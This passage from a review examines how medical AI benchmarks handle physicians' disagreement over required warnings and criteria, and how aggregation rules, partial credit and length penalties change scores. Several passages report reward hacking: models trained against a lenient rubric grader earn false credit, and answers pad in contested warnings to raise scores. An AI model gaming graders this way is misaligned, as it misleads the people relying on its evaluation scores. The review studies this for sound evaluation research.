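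The panel studies compared people who provide a treatment with people who don't. HealthBench's first test compared topics, so it would not detect disagreement between specialties, such as cardiologists and surgeons, if that disagreement were equally common in all topics. A high split rate in ophthalmology doesn't show that eye doctors differ from other doctors, because both graders could be GPs.

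In HealthBench, differences in leniency between individual physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. This limits how large a specialty effect could be, without relying on guesses about anyone's specialty. If surgeons were generally much stricter than GPs, the figure would have to be higher, because that gap would also appear as a difference between individual physicians.

But the panels mostly found instead that specialists favour particular treatments, which largely cancels out in an overall average. Dutch surgeons considered a procedure appropriate in 27.9% of cases and cardiologists in 30.3% when their ratings of bypass and angioplasty are averaged, but they were more than 7 points apart on angioplasty alone. A vascular surgeon grading for HealthBench could likewise be strict about warnings for a cold leg and relaxed about everything else, with almost no effect on the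 2.4%.

The graders were also marking answers rather than deciding which criteria were needed, so the two sets of results are compatible. Specialty may have little effect on how doctors mark answers using a general list, but more effect on what they would include in a list about their own work.

To test directly whether specialties differ, researchers could ask physicians which warnings are necessary and record each physician's specialty. NOHARM's individual ratings might already contain an answer, since two specialists and an internist rated most of its actions.

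### Why specialists might want different warnings

The obvious explanation for the panel results is that doctors gain income and status from the procedures they perform. In the survey of angiography by Ayanian, Landrum and Normand, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated angiography for uncomplicated patients higher than other cardiologists did. Relias Media's *Physicians give mixed angiography ratings* reports that the ratings were still within one point of each other for 17 of the 20 types of patient. The difference between the two groups of cardiologists suggests that ratings depend on the procedures doctors perform as well as the specialty they trained in.

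But having a stake in a procedure can't explain everything. The Dutch surgeons rated bypass lower than the cardiologists did for chronic stable angina, the largest group of cases. They were also more sceptical of both procedures during a heart attack. A doctor may also have chosen to perform an operation because they already believed in it, or may have seen it work many times. None of these panel comparisons can separate belief and experience from self-interest.

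Carpenter and colleagues think their results probably reflect participants' clinical experience. Few of the GPs or mental health professionals had used brief psychodynamic therapy extensively, but in the recorded discussions some GPs said they applied its principles in their everyday work. That might explain why GPs rated the therapy a little higher even though they had little to gain from it.

Having seen a rare harm is a more plausible reason for wanting a warning about it. This has some support from Sebastian and colleagues' 12 interviews, in which surgeons who had seen bile duct injuries were more open about them. But consultants in the same study listed fewer risks than their juniors, so more experience doesn't always lead to more warnings.

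Doctors in different specialties also see different patients. A vascular surgeon sees people whose cold leg turned out to be an emergency, including some who came too late. A GP sees many more people with aching legs, nearly all in no danger, and may worry about frightening them. Both could reason well from their own patients and still disagree about whether the warning belongs in every answer. The panel studies didn't measure the effect of seeing different patients, or whether fear of being sued makes some specialties more cautious.

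A stake might have the opposite effect for warnings. Hutchings and Raine found that people who are subject to performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. A required warning is a performance criterion for whoever has to give it. GPs might therefore resist a rule requiring them to mention a rare emergency to every patient with sore legs, while vascular surgeons, who rarely have that conversation, might support it. Liability could instead lead GPs to support the rule, because giving the warning protects them if something goes wrong. These studies did not test either prediction.

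### Agreement between lawyers and between financial experts

Reported agreement is higher for rubrics in law and finance than for HealthBench, though the figures again depend on what the experts were asked to judge. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 tasks in the two fields, with 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. For each task, one expert wrote the rubric and a second reviewed and edited it. An independent expert then marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them.

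"Agree" meant that the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, not that an answer had to meet it. PRBench uses points to show how necessary a criterion is, with 8 to 10 for one that is essential, 4 to 7 for one that improves the answer but isn't strictly required, and 1 to 3 for one that is optional. A validator could therefore approve an optional criterion without thinking that an answer was faulty for not meeting it. In the RAND/UCLA panels' terms, the 93.9% is closer to agreement that something is appropriate than to agreement that it is necessary.

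The figure also doesn't measure how often a second expert would have written the same list. The validators judged criteria that somebody had already proposed, and anything they thought was missing isn't counted. Even so, objections were common enough to affect most rubrics. If they were spread evenly, a rubric with 17 criteria would have about a 34% chance of receiving no objections.

Akyürek and colleagues separately measured how far experts agreed when grading answers. Two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks, marking whether each criterion was present. Kappa was 0.589 and macro F1 was 0.813, compared with roughly 0.38 and 0.69 for HealthBench. The wording of the criteria probably helped. Under PRBench's rules, each criterion should test a single point and contain everything a grader needs. For example, one finance criterion requires at least three numerical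 early warning triggers and gives examples, so a grader mostly has to count. The team also encouraged question writers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. The equivalent in a medical question would be to name the patient's other tablets.

Some of PRBench's criteria cover caveats. The legal rubrics have a category for risk and ethical disclosure, which includes flagging limitations and adding disclaimers "where necessary", and the finance rubrics have one for financial and regulatory risks. But both agreement figures pool all the categories, so experts could have agreed less about disclaimers than about points of law. The validators and the rubric writers were also experts in the same subject, so the 93.9% figure doesn't show whether a tax lawyer and an accountant would want the same warnings for the same client.

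## How recent medical benchmarks settle which criteria count

Medical benchmark developers have to turn several physicians' opinions into one fixed list of criteria. They need rules for who proposes criteria, whether anyone else can reject them, and what happens when reviewers disagree. Different rules can produce quite different lists from the same opinions.

### Two experts and 272 criteria

Some of the clearest figures on how often experts dispute a criterion come from a study of rubrics that language models wrote. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train chatbots on such rubrics. Three models each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a medical question. A fourth model removes faulty criteria and groups those that make the same point. A criterion is kept only if all three models proposed it, and each question ends up with at most ten criteria of its own.

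To test the results, two medical experts reviewed criteria for 17 questions. For each question they saw one list from the full process and one list of the same length from a single model, without knowing which was which. They judged all 272 criteria separately, on four points:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa | Criteria in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medically valid | 99.3% | 0.496 | 2 |
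| States a single requirement | 90.1% | 0.573 | 27 |
| Clinically relevant | 93.0% | 0.475 | 19 |
| Distinct from the rest of the list | 93.0% | 0.357 | 19 |
| Passes all four tests | 80.9% | 0.463 | 52 |

We can learn very little from the kappa for validity because, as with the vascular surgeons, it depends on three verdicts. Together, the agreement figures and published pass rates imply that both experts rejected one criterion as invalid and that each rejected one more that the other accepted.

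The figures for relevance are more useful. Both experts accepted 243 criteria, both rejected 10, and they disagreed on 19. When one expert judged a criterion irrelevant, the other agreed only about half the time.

At least 17 of those 19 disputes concerned the single-model lists. On the lists from the full process, each expert rejected 1 of the 136 criteria as irrelevant. Keeping only the criteria that all three models proposed therefore seems to remove most of those that experts would dispute. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can also exclude a useful criterion that only one or two models identified, and a warning about a rare emergency could easily be one of these. Model-written criteria also appear to be a poor substitute for experts' own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based testing, cites a benchmark in which AI graders became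 about 27% more accurate when expert criteria replaced model-written ones.

The experts were told to count a criterion as relevant if meeting it would materially improve the answer, even if it was only a useful optional detail. So the 93.0%, like PRBench's 93.9%, doesn't measure agreement on what is necessary.

Zhu and colleagues left the disagreements between their two experts unsettled, so we can compare the effects of different rules. A benchmark limited to criteria that pass all four tests would keep 183 of the 272 if both experts had to approve, and 235 if one expert's approval were enough. The choice of rule alone makes a difference of about three criteria per question.

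### HealthBench: agreement on a short general list

HealthBench's Consensus subset uses only the general criteria that recur across conversations. Physicians also classified the conversations through what Borgohain and Mariathas call a separate consensus process, for example by whether each conversation described an emergency. At least two physicians reportedly had to validate a general criterion for a conversation before it counted for that conversation.

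That rule is stricter when fewer physicians review each criterion. Suppose 30% of all physicians would approve a criterion. With two reviewers, both would approve it 9% of the time. With five reviewers, at least two would approve it 47% of the time, even though most physicians would reject it.

The rule ensures that no general criterion rests on one physician's opinion, but a caveat can disappear when physicians divide over it. If the benchmark applied an urgent-referral criterion only where most physicians saw an emergency, an answer to one of the 29 emergency-theme conversations without a majority category would lose no points under that criterion for failing to send the user to hospital. The rubric would not show whether any physician had thought a referral necessary.

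The rule also doesn't cover the criteria written for a single conversation, which probably contain most of HealthBench's caveats.

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, concentrates on case-specific criteria. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases in which clinicians ask a chatbot professional questions, and each case has its own rubric. Three or more physicians reportedly write and adjudicate each rubric in three phases. That would be clearly better than leaving the list to one author. How much better depends largely on whether the later physicians write down their own criteria before they see the first physician's, because someone who edits a finished list is more likely to notice a wrong criterion than a missing one.

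HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for answer length, which reduces the reward for mentioning every caveat a physician might list.

### ClinConsensus: one author and a reviewer

*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases, each with exactly 30 criteria, and 141 physicians wrote and checked them. A case went through four steps:

1. A physician wrote the case and its criteria, using guidelines, local practice and a bank of 73 general criteria as references.
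2. Another physician reviewed the case and could send it back. For about 2,000 of the cases, the rule was to drop a case that still had problems after three rounds of revision.
3. Physicians graded answers to the case from three chatbots, and the case was dropped if the combined score was above 50%.
4. Senior clinicians audited about 20% of the remaining cases, and revised or removed any that failed.

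The audit is the only step described as checking whether criteria were necessary, and it covered a fifth of the cases. In the other cases, a criterion could reach the final list because its author wanted it and the reviewer saw nothing wrong with it.

The researchers also fixed the number of criteria at 30 per case, because most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. Someone who could think of only 28 had to add two, and someone with 32 had to drop two or merge some. All 30 had equal weight, so a caveat added to fill the list counted as much as an instruction to call an ambulance.

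Dropping the easy cases may also have raised the share of unusual rubrics. Chatbots can score badly on a case because it is hard or because its author asked for things that few other physicians would have included, and the 50% rule keeps both kinds.

#### The bank of 73 criteria

Rubric writers who use the bank consider the same questions but can still answer them differently. Under one item, an answer shouldn't offer a generic disclaimer in place of substance. Under another, it should encourage users to work with professionals, for example by stating that the information can't replace medical advice. An answer can satisfy both by giving useful advice and then adding the disclaimer. But rubric writers still have to decide whether to require the disclaimer, which Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about.

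The items on emergencies leave rubric writers a similar choice. An answer should begin with the symptoms that call for urgent care if such care is a reasonable possibility, but it should also avoid alarming people about unlikely events. For a question about aching legs, a writer could cite the first item to require a warning about a cold, painful leg, or the second to leave it out.

#### Testing the criteria on physicians' answers

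Unlike most benchmarks, ClinConsensus asked physicians to answer 285 of its cases themselves. A separate group of physicians graded the answers and found that they met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (34%), or an average of about 10 of the 30 in each case.

The benchmark uses that average as a threshold and gives no credit on its main measure to an answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria. The median physician's answer met 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would have scored zero on that measure.

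If all 30 criteria were required, the average physician's answer would have had about 20 omissions. Physicians may have left out some of these points for brevity or because they forgot them, and the same may be true of the doctors who answered the Kenyan scenarios and the NOHARM cases. But many of the criteria probably describe desirable extras. When physicians graded chatbots' answers to 250 cases, they marked 51% to 54% of the criteria as met, compared with 34% for physicians' answers, although the two sets of cases may differ.

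The makers call the threshold of 10 a reference point for coverage, not a standard of clinical safety, which seems right. The share of physicians' answers that met each criterion would be better evidence of what a good answer must include. A warning that 90% of physicians included without prompting is much more likely to be necessary than one that 5% included, though the 5% might still be right.

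### Med Evidence Bench: a source for every medical claim

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench. Every criterion in the benchmark that makes a medical claim must cite a passage in a guideline, consensus statement, textbook or similar document, rather than rely on a physician's approval alone.

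Fourteen clinicians worked on the benchmark's 6,411 criteria. Two advisers defined the scope, seven specialists wrote criteria, three verifiers audited the evidence, and two independent reviewers settled disputes. The verifiers used a program that searched about 40,000 documents and labelled each criterion by whether the evidence supported it, was insufficient, or didn't apply to the patient. Physicians then revised the material and resubmitted it until every criterion they kept had a suitable source. A physician with a direct conflict of interest couldn't take part in the final decision on a disputed criterion.

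This is a good way to settle arguments about facts. If two specialists disagree about the kidney function at which a drug becomes dangerous, they can read the passage. When a guideline changes, the team can also find the criteria that depend on it.

But a source for a claim doesn't show that an answer has to include it. For example, a guideline might establish that stopping a blood thinner raises the risk of a clot, but not whether an answer should mention this to someone who only asked when to take the drug.

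In Med Evidence Bench's cases based on laboratory reports, some criteria require the answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, although the question only asks for an interpretation of the report. Ten chatbots earned on average 16.5% of the points for these criteria, compared with 36.6% for applying the evidence to the patient. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points, but they defend the requirement because naming the source lets a clinician check the advice. That is a reasonable judgment by the benchmark's makers, but another physician could also reasonably treat the citation as optional.

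Once the criteria were fixed, physicians applied them consistently. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria graded one chatbot's answers to 159 cases. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician's grades with the verdict of the other two, after a fourth physician had resolved any disagreement between those two. Kappa averaged 0.81, but because of that extra step it isn't directly comparable with the 0.38 for pairs of HealthBench graders. Kappa was lower, at 0.48 to 0.69, on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly. The researchers didn't have physicians answer the cases, so they have no figure to compare with the 34% from ClinConsensus.

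### GAPS: criteria from a guideline instead of a physician

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, propose taking individual physicians out of the writing altogether. They object that in benchmarks like HealthBench, people write and weight each point without a transparent reason for putting one above another. Their own benchmark starts from an American guideline on lung cancer, the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one further step of citations. For each question, a program then does the following:

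1. It defines the kind of patient, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome.
2. It searches for evidence in the order used by GRADE, a standard system for grading medical evidence. Guidelines come first, then reviews, trials and weaker studies.
3. If it finds too little, it broadens the search. If sources conflict, it records the conflict and gives priority to stronger evidence from similar patients.
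4. It drafts an answer and sorts the contents into "must-have", "should-have" and "nice-to-have" criteria. It also lists errors that a safe answer must avoid.

The result is 1,691 criteria for 92 questions. Anyone who doubts a criterion can look up its source, and the list doesn't depend on any physician's personal habits.

However, an evidence grade describes how certain a claim is, not how important it is. The program therefore still needs a rule for what an answer must include. It classes the central recommendation as "must-have", supporting qualifiers as "should-have" and counselling points as "nice-to-have". By these definitions, most of the caveats that physicians disagree about would fall into the lower two tiers.

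The program also seems to apply the tiers unevenly. The 39 factual questions have from 0 to 12 must-have criteria each. A factual question presumably has a correct answer, which should count as a must-have, so it's hard to see how any could have none.

Chen and colleagues report 90% agreement with five senior clinicians and a kappa of 0.77. They describe this as a check on the questions in their abstract, but as a check on the automated grading in their methods section. Either way, the figures don't show whether the clinicians would have chosen the same criteria.

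#### When guidelines conflict or say nothing

The main objection to this approach is that guidelines also disagree, as the red flags for back pain show. A benchmark built around a single guideline avoids most of these conflicts, but someone has to choose the guideline. Med Evidence Bench draws on many guidelines, and Zhao and colleagues had to send unresolved conflicts to independent experts, which brings back the individual judgement that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid. The bank in ClinConsensus ranks guidelines by origin, with Chinese ones first and East Asian ones next, which gives a consistent answer but still required someone to choose the ranking.

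Guidelines also leave out many everyday caveats. A lung cancer guideline is written for doctors choosing tests and treatments, so it is unlikely to cover whether a chatbot should remind users that it isn't a professional, or what to tell someone who asks about "my other tablets" without naming them. GAPS has few questions that would reveal these omissions, because Chen and colleagues excluded any patient scenario without adequate evidence. They kept seven questions with only partial evidence, and the program still gave these an average of about four must-have criteria each, slightly more than it gave to scenarios with full support.

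If answers lost points only for omitting warnings found in guidelines, an answer could leave out a warning that nearly every doctor gives but no committee has thought to write down, and lose nothing. The rule would protect answers from one physician's eccentric demands, and a defender of guidelines could argue that a warning's absence from them is evidence that an answer doesn't need it.

### What happens to the disputed criteria

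The table compares how a criterion gets onto each list and what happens when there is a split:

| Benchmark | Who proposes a criterion | Who can reject it | What happens to a split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Consensus | The makers of a general list | Physicians who judge the conversation | The criterion is left out if too few validate it |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | Other physicians | Adjudication |
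| ClinConsensus | The author of the case | A second physician, and senior auditors for about 20% of cases | Revision, and removal of the case if that fails |
| Med Evidence Bench | Seven specialists | Three verifiers | Two independent reviewers decide |
| ConRub-Med | Three language models | A fourth model | The criterion is dropped unless all three proposed it |
| GAPS | A program reading a guideline and its citations | The same program | Stronger evidence takes priority |

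Suppose three physicians consider whether an answer about aching legs must include the warning about a cold leg, and two say yes. A benchmark that requires unanimity will leave the warning out. A benchmark that has a reviewer adjudicate will include it if the reviewer sides with the majority. Neither rubric will show that the physicians disagreed.

Removing a whole case hides even more disagreement. ClinConsensus can remove a case when revision fails, and NOHARM's specialists also excluded some cases. In both, agreement on the remaining cases may look higher than it would be in practice.

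ClinConsensus and Med Evidence Bench report how many physicians took part and how many criteria they produced, but not how many criteria were disputed, rewritten or dropped. PRBench and JHealthBench-L report how often reviewers objected to a finished criterion, but those figures leave out criteria that an earlier reviewer had removed.

Publishing the individual votes, including those on rejected criteria, would take little extra work because the physicians have already voted. Other researchers could then rebuild the list of criteria under a stricter or looser rule and check whether the points a chatbot left out would still count as omissions.

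## What disagreement does to a score for incompleteness

When experts disagree over whether an answer must include a warning, whoever runs the benchmark still has to decide how many points to deduct if it is missing. The same answer can get full marks or fail depending on that decision.

Suppose five experts consider the question about how to tell whether leg symptoms come from poor blood flow. All five agree on seven things a good answer must contain, and three also require a warning to go to an emergency department if a leg suddenly turns cold, pale or numb. All eight criteria carry equal weight. A chatbot's answer meets the seven but lacks the warning.

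By majority rule, the warning is a full criterion and the answer scores 7/8, or 87.5%. If only unanimous criteria count, the warning drops off the list and the answer scores 7/7, or 100%. If the warning is worth 0.6 of a criterion because 60% of the experts support it, the score is 7/7.6, or 92.1%. If one expert's vote is enough, the answer is simply incomplete. The table shows what happens with other votes:

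| Experts who require the warning | Majority | Unanimity | Weighted by support | One expert is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | Incomplete |
| 2 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | Incomplete |
| 3 of 5 | 87.5% | 100% | 92.1% | Incomplete |
| 4 of 5 | 87.5% | 100% | 89.7% | Incomplete |
| 5 of 5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | Incomplete |

### When each rule makes sense

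Majority rule makes sense if there is a right answer and each expert is more likely than not to find it. If each of five experts is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. Majority rule therefore suits disputes about facts, such as how quickly a leg without blood flow suffers permanent damage. It is less suited to disputes about values, because the majority then mostly reflects who was on the panel.

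A panel of five is also very small. Even if exactly 60% of all physicians would require the warning, another panel of five would vote against it 32% of the time, which would raise the same answer's score from 87.5% to 100%.

Some test makers require more than a bare majority. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes a test in which applicants judge whether responses to a situation are appropriate. The makers kept an item only if at least 70% of their panel agreed on the answer, and so removed 176 of 588 items (30%). The same threshold would also remove the warning about the cold leg.

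Requiring a panel to be unanimous makes it harder to count an omission as an error. That's defensible when the error is serious, and NOHARM requires unanimity before calling an error severe. But the rule gets stricter as the panel grows, so a benchmark could raise every chatbot's score just by adding experts. If 90% of physicians would require a warning, a panel of five would unanimously require it 59% of the time and a panel of ten only 35% of the time.

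Weighting by support counts a warning in proportion to the share of experts who voted for it. The resulting score of 92.1% is close to 92.5%, the average of the experts' individual scores (three would give 87.5% and two would give 100%). This method is reasonable for comparing chatbots over many answers, since one changed vote never moves the score much. It describes a single answer badly, because none of the five experts would give it 92.1%. Averaging the psychiatrists' opposed standards had the same defect. The weight also depends only on how many experts want a warning, not on how important they think it is. A warning that three experts think could save a leg gets the same 0.6 as one that three experts consider required but minor.

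The rule that one expert is enough makes sense if leaving out a needed warning is much worse than including an unneeded one, which may well be true for a short list of grave dangers. But the rule gets looser as the panel grows. A warning that only 10% of physicians would require has a 41% chance of getting onto the list with five experts and an 88% chance with twenty. If each of the five experts added one more warning that nobody else wanted, the list would grow to 13 criteria, and the answer about leg symptoms would meet 54% of them.

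Disagreement matters more if one failure can cancel everything else. Zhao and colleagues award no points for a question if the answer makes any of a list of safety-critical errors, including omitting a required calculation. If the missing warning were on such a list, the answer would score 0% by majority vote and 100% under unanimity. A rule this harsh may still be workable when the errors are spelled out. Physicians agreed better on these listed errors than on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly (a mean macro F1 of 0.930, compared with 0.801).

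### How splits add up

Physicians can split on any criterion in a rubric, and most rubrics have many. In HealthBench, two physicians gave different verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion about 22% of the time. If they split independently at that rate, the chance that they agree on all twelve criteria of a rubric is:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The chance is 14% for the eight criteria in the leg example and less than 0.1% for a list of 30, like those in ClinConsensus.

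The effect of disagreement on the score depends on how the benchmark combines the verdicts. If it adds them up, disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Two physicians would differ on 2.6 of the twelve criteria on average. If neither physician were generally stricter, the gap between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 13.5 percentage points for one answer, but less than half a point for the average of 1,000 answers. A benchmark's average can therefore be quite stable even though its scores for single answers vary from one physician to another. Disagreements don't cancel in a verdict of "complete", which requires every criterion to be met, so a single disagreement can reverse it.

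#### Are the splits independent?

Physicians' disagreements probably cluster in some rubrics. HealthBench's physicians split more often when the user had left something out, so they may split on several criteria for a vague question and on none for a clear one. Suppose they split on 13% of verdicts in half of the rubrics and 31% in the other half. The average is still 22%, but they would agree on all twelve criteria 10% of the time, instead of the 5% expected if the rate were 22% in every rubric. At the extreme, if they split on every criterion in 22% of answers and on none in the rest, they would agree completely 78% of the time.

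Criteria also overlap. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) took 105 HealthBench questions and had a chatbot edit its own answers to fail one criterion they had met or meet one they had failed. The chatbot didn't see the other criteria while editing. For 53% of the criteria that the answer had originally met, and 29% of those it had failed, the edit also changed the result on at least one other criterion in the experts' rubric. An AI model graded the answers, so this doesn't show how often physicians who disagree on one criterion also disagree on another. But if two criteria depend on the same sentence, physicians who disagree about that sentence will probably disagree on both.

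The average stays at 2.6 splits per answer however the splits are distributed. If they cluster, more answers have none and the rest have more each. Clustering also makes the benchmark's average less precise than the number of criteria suggests, because twelve overlapping criteria provide less information than twelve separate ones.

An answer can also lose points twice for one omission when criteria overlap. If one of the eight criteria required the signs of a sudden blockage and another required the instruction to go to hospital, an answer missing only this warning would score 75%. Zhao and colleagues had their physicians merge or rewrite criteria so that no medical claim counted more than once in a question.

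### What it means for a grader to match physicians

Physicians' disagreement limits any grader's score, as it does GPT-4.1's in HealthBench. Suppose an AI program has to predict each expert's vote on the eight criteria. It can match all five experts on the seven agreed criteria. On the warning, "required" matches three experts and "not required" matches two, so the program's highest possible score is (7 + 0.6)/8, or 95%. For any yes-or-no item, the limit is the share of experts on the larger side, and for a whole benchmark it is the average of those shares. When experts disagree, even a program that reaches the limit will appear to have made mistakes, because it can't match the experts in the minority as well.

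Comparing the program with the majority verdict removes the limit in principle, because the program can then score 100%. But the majority verdict can be wrong, or change with the panel. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an estimate that when a reference standard is only 70% reproducible, a program's agreement with it can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. One way to get this range is to suppose that the program and the reference are each wrong on 30% of the items. They agree on every item if they make the same mistakes, and on 40% if their mistakes never overlap.

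Researchers often respond to this disagreement by checking whether a program agrees with physicians about as often as a second physician does, as they did with GPT-4.1. But a program that marked every HealthBench criterion "met" without reading the answer would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts, almost as many as another physician does (78%). Its macro F1 would reveal the problem, at about 0.44, far below the physicians' scores, but less crude programs can also look better than they are.

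When several physicians grade answers, their mistakes partly cancel out, but a grading program tends to repeat its own. If it counts "see a doctor if you're worried" as an emergency warning, it will probably do so in every answer, and a chatbot trained on its scores may learn to write that sentence.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which criteria each answer met. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria. As training went on, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for new criteria. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit, weighted by points, early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

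In 16.6% of the false credits across all the training runs, which also covered science questions, the grader in effect gave full marks to an answer that made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger models could be wrong too, but a grader's average agreement before training is a poor guide to what it will reward later.

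Zhao and colleagues' automated grader did well on the usual comparison, with a macro F1 of 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues. Zhao and colleagues still treat it as an approximation, partly because it may share biases with the chatbots it grades. Even a grader that always detected when the warning was missing would take points off for the omission if the rubric required the warning when it never should have.

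### Partial credit in medical exams

Medical educators have a long-established way to give credit for answers that only some experts would choose. In a script concordance test, a student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact, and says on a scale from −2 to +2 whether the fact makes the diagnosis less or more likely. Other versions ask about tests and treatments. The cases are deliberately uncertain. A panel of experienced physicians takes the test separately, and their answers supply the marks:

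credit = number of panellists who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives an example in which 15 panellists choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0. A student gets 1 point for choosing −2, 0.13 for −1, about 0.07 for 0, and nothing for a positive answer.

Three experts would include the warning about the cold leg and two would leave it out, so an answer without it would get 2/3 of a point, for a total of 7.67/8, or 95.8%. This method is more generous than weighting by support, but it also penalizes an answer for including a warning that most experts would leave out, which a rubric that only counts omissions does not do. If only two of the five wanted the warning, an answer that included it would get 2/3 of a point and an answer without it would get the full point.

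Fournier and colleagues recommend panels of 10 to 20 experts, with at least 15 for high-stakes exams, so five would be too few. They also say that questions that divide the panel very widely mostly add noise.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect clinical skill. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, general practitioners averaged 70.4 and a group of students 64.9, though only 13 general practitioners took part. Chatbots have also been tested this way. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the best of four models from 2024 scored 63.6% on 750 questions, below senior residents and attending physicians.

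#### Objections to the scoring

*Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) concludes that this way of scoring "cannot be recommended", and raises three main objections.

One problem is that the scoring key can be illogical. Suppose seven panellists think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely, seven think it makes it less likely, and one thinks it makes no difference. Students who give either of the opposite answers get full credit, and a student who picks the answer in between gets almost none.

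Studies of the test's reliability had also mostly ignored differences between panels and between panellists. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* later showed that scores vary with the panel. The same 985 students had a median score of 69.1 when 20 residents supplied the scoring key, 67.1 with 20 less experienced physicians and 65.4 with 20 experienced ones.

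The remaining objection is that students can exploit the scale by avoiding the extremes, which panellists choose less often. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one test and found that a student who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the real examinees.

That test had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, tried the same strategy on three tests with panels of at least 15. An examinee who answered 0 throughout would have scored 52 to 53 on each test, well above random guessing (36 to 43). Lubarsky and colleagues say that this replicates the earlier result, but it is weaker, because the strategy scored below the average examinee on all three tests. On one test it roughly matched the average for the least experienced students. They found no sign that any examinee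 had tried it.

On the one test where this was tried, the trick no longer helped after most of the questions whose most popular answer was 0 were removed. But the test now does little to measure the useful skill of recognising information that makes no difference.

Partial credit for warnings could have a similar weakness, because a vague sentence might earn some credit from experts on both sides. The formula also can't distinguish a reasonable minority view from a mistake. If the two experts who didn't require the warning had forgotten that a leg artery can block suddenly, an answer without the warning would still earn 2/3 of a point. It is also unclear whether partial credit improves scoring much. *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (2005) compared two partial-credit methods with three that allow only one right answer, and Lubarsky and colleagues report that it found few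 differences in how well the methods performed.

### Rare but grave warnings

There is good reason to require some warnings that most experts would leave out, because a missing warning could lead to the loss of a leg, while an unneeded one takes most readers only a few seconds to read. If only one expert in five requires a warning, and we treat that as a 20% chance that it would save the leg of one reader in 10,000, the expected benefit among 100,000 readers is two legs saved. If the warning also sends 100 people to hospital unnecessarily, that is 50 such visits per leg saved, which many people would accept. The four experts who voted against requiring the warning might accept that too, since they may have thought the warning unnecessary but not harmful.

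But the same argument applies to every further warning. Thirty warnings with these numbers would cause up to 3,000 needless visits, and readers might start to ignore the warnings, as doctors do with drug alerts. A vote of one in five also isn't a 20% probability, because the lone expert may be the only one who treats blocked arteries, or may just be unusually anxious.

Support from a minority of experts seems enough to require a warning when the harm is grave, the experts who want the warning can explain how it would prevent that harm, and the list of required warnings stays short. Minority support is a poor general rule, especially for a benchmark, because many rubrics give a point for each listed item and deduct nothing for unlisted ones. A developer who didn't know which contested warnings the experts had chosen would score best by including them all.

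### Do longer answers score higher?

Zhao and colleagues asked two chatbots for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 scenarios, and scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for each additional 1,000 characters. Some of this may be a real improvement, because asking for detail changes what an answer covers as well as its length. When the researchers adjusted all ten chatbots' scores for length, the ranking on cases built from laboratory reports stayed the same. On the other cases, Kimi-K3 overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place.

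*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives the formula for HealthBench Professional's length adjustment. Scores run from 0 to 1 and length is in characters:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000)

An answer therefore loses about 2.9 percentage points for each 1,000 characters above 2,000, and a shorter answer gains at the same rate. For HealthBench Hard, a more difficult set of HealthBench conversations, the report uses a steeper rate of 7.8 points per 1,000 characters. The adjusted scores and approximate answer lengths imply that this steeper rate lowered KMed-31B's score from about 42% to 25% and raised GPT-5.6-sol's from about 39% to 41%.

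Even so, the adjustment is too small to discourage many contested warnings. HealthBench Professional's formula deducts about 0.6 points for a warning of 200 characters. In a rubric with eight equal criteria, the warning gains 12.5 points if it is one of them, so adding it raises the expected score whenever the chance of that is above about 5%. With 30 equal criteria, the threshold is about 18%. At the steeper rate, the two thresholds are about 13% and 47%.

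Developers adapt to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made up of several AI agents. Its developers found that answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. They attribute the low score to missing content, though the questions that got short answers may also have been different. They then gave the system a target length, which cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

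#### Training on rubrics

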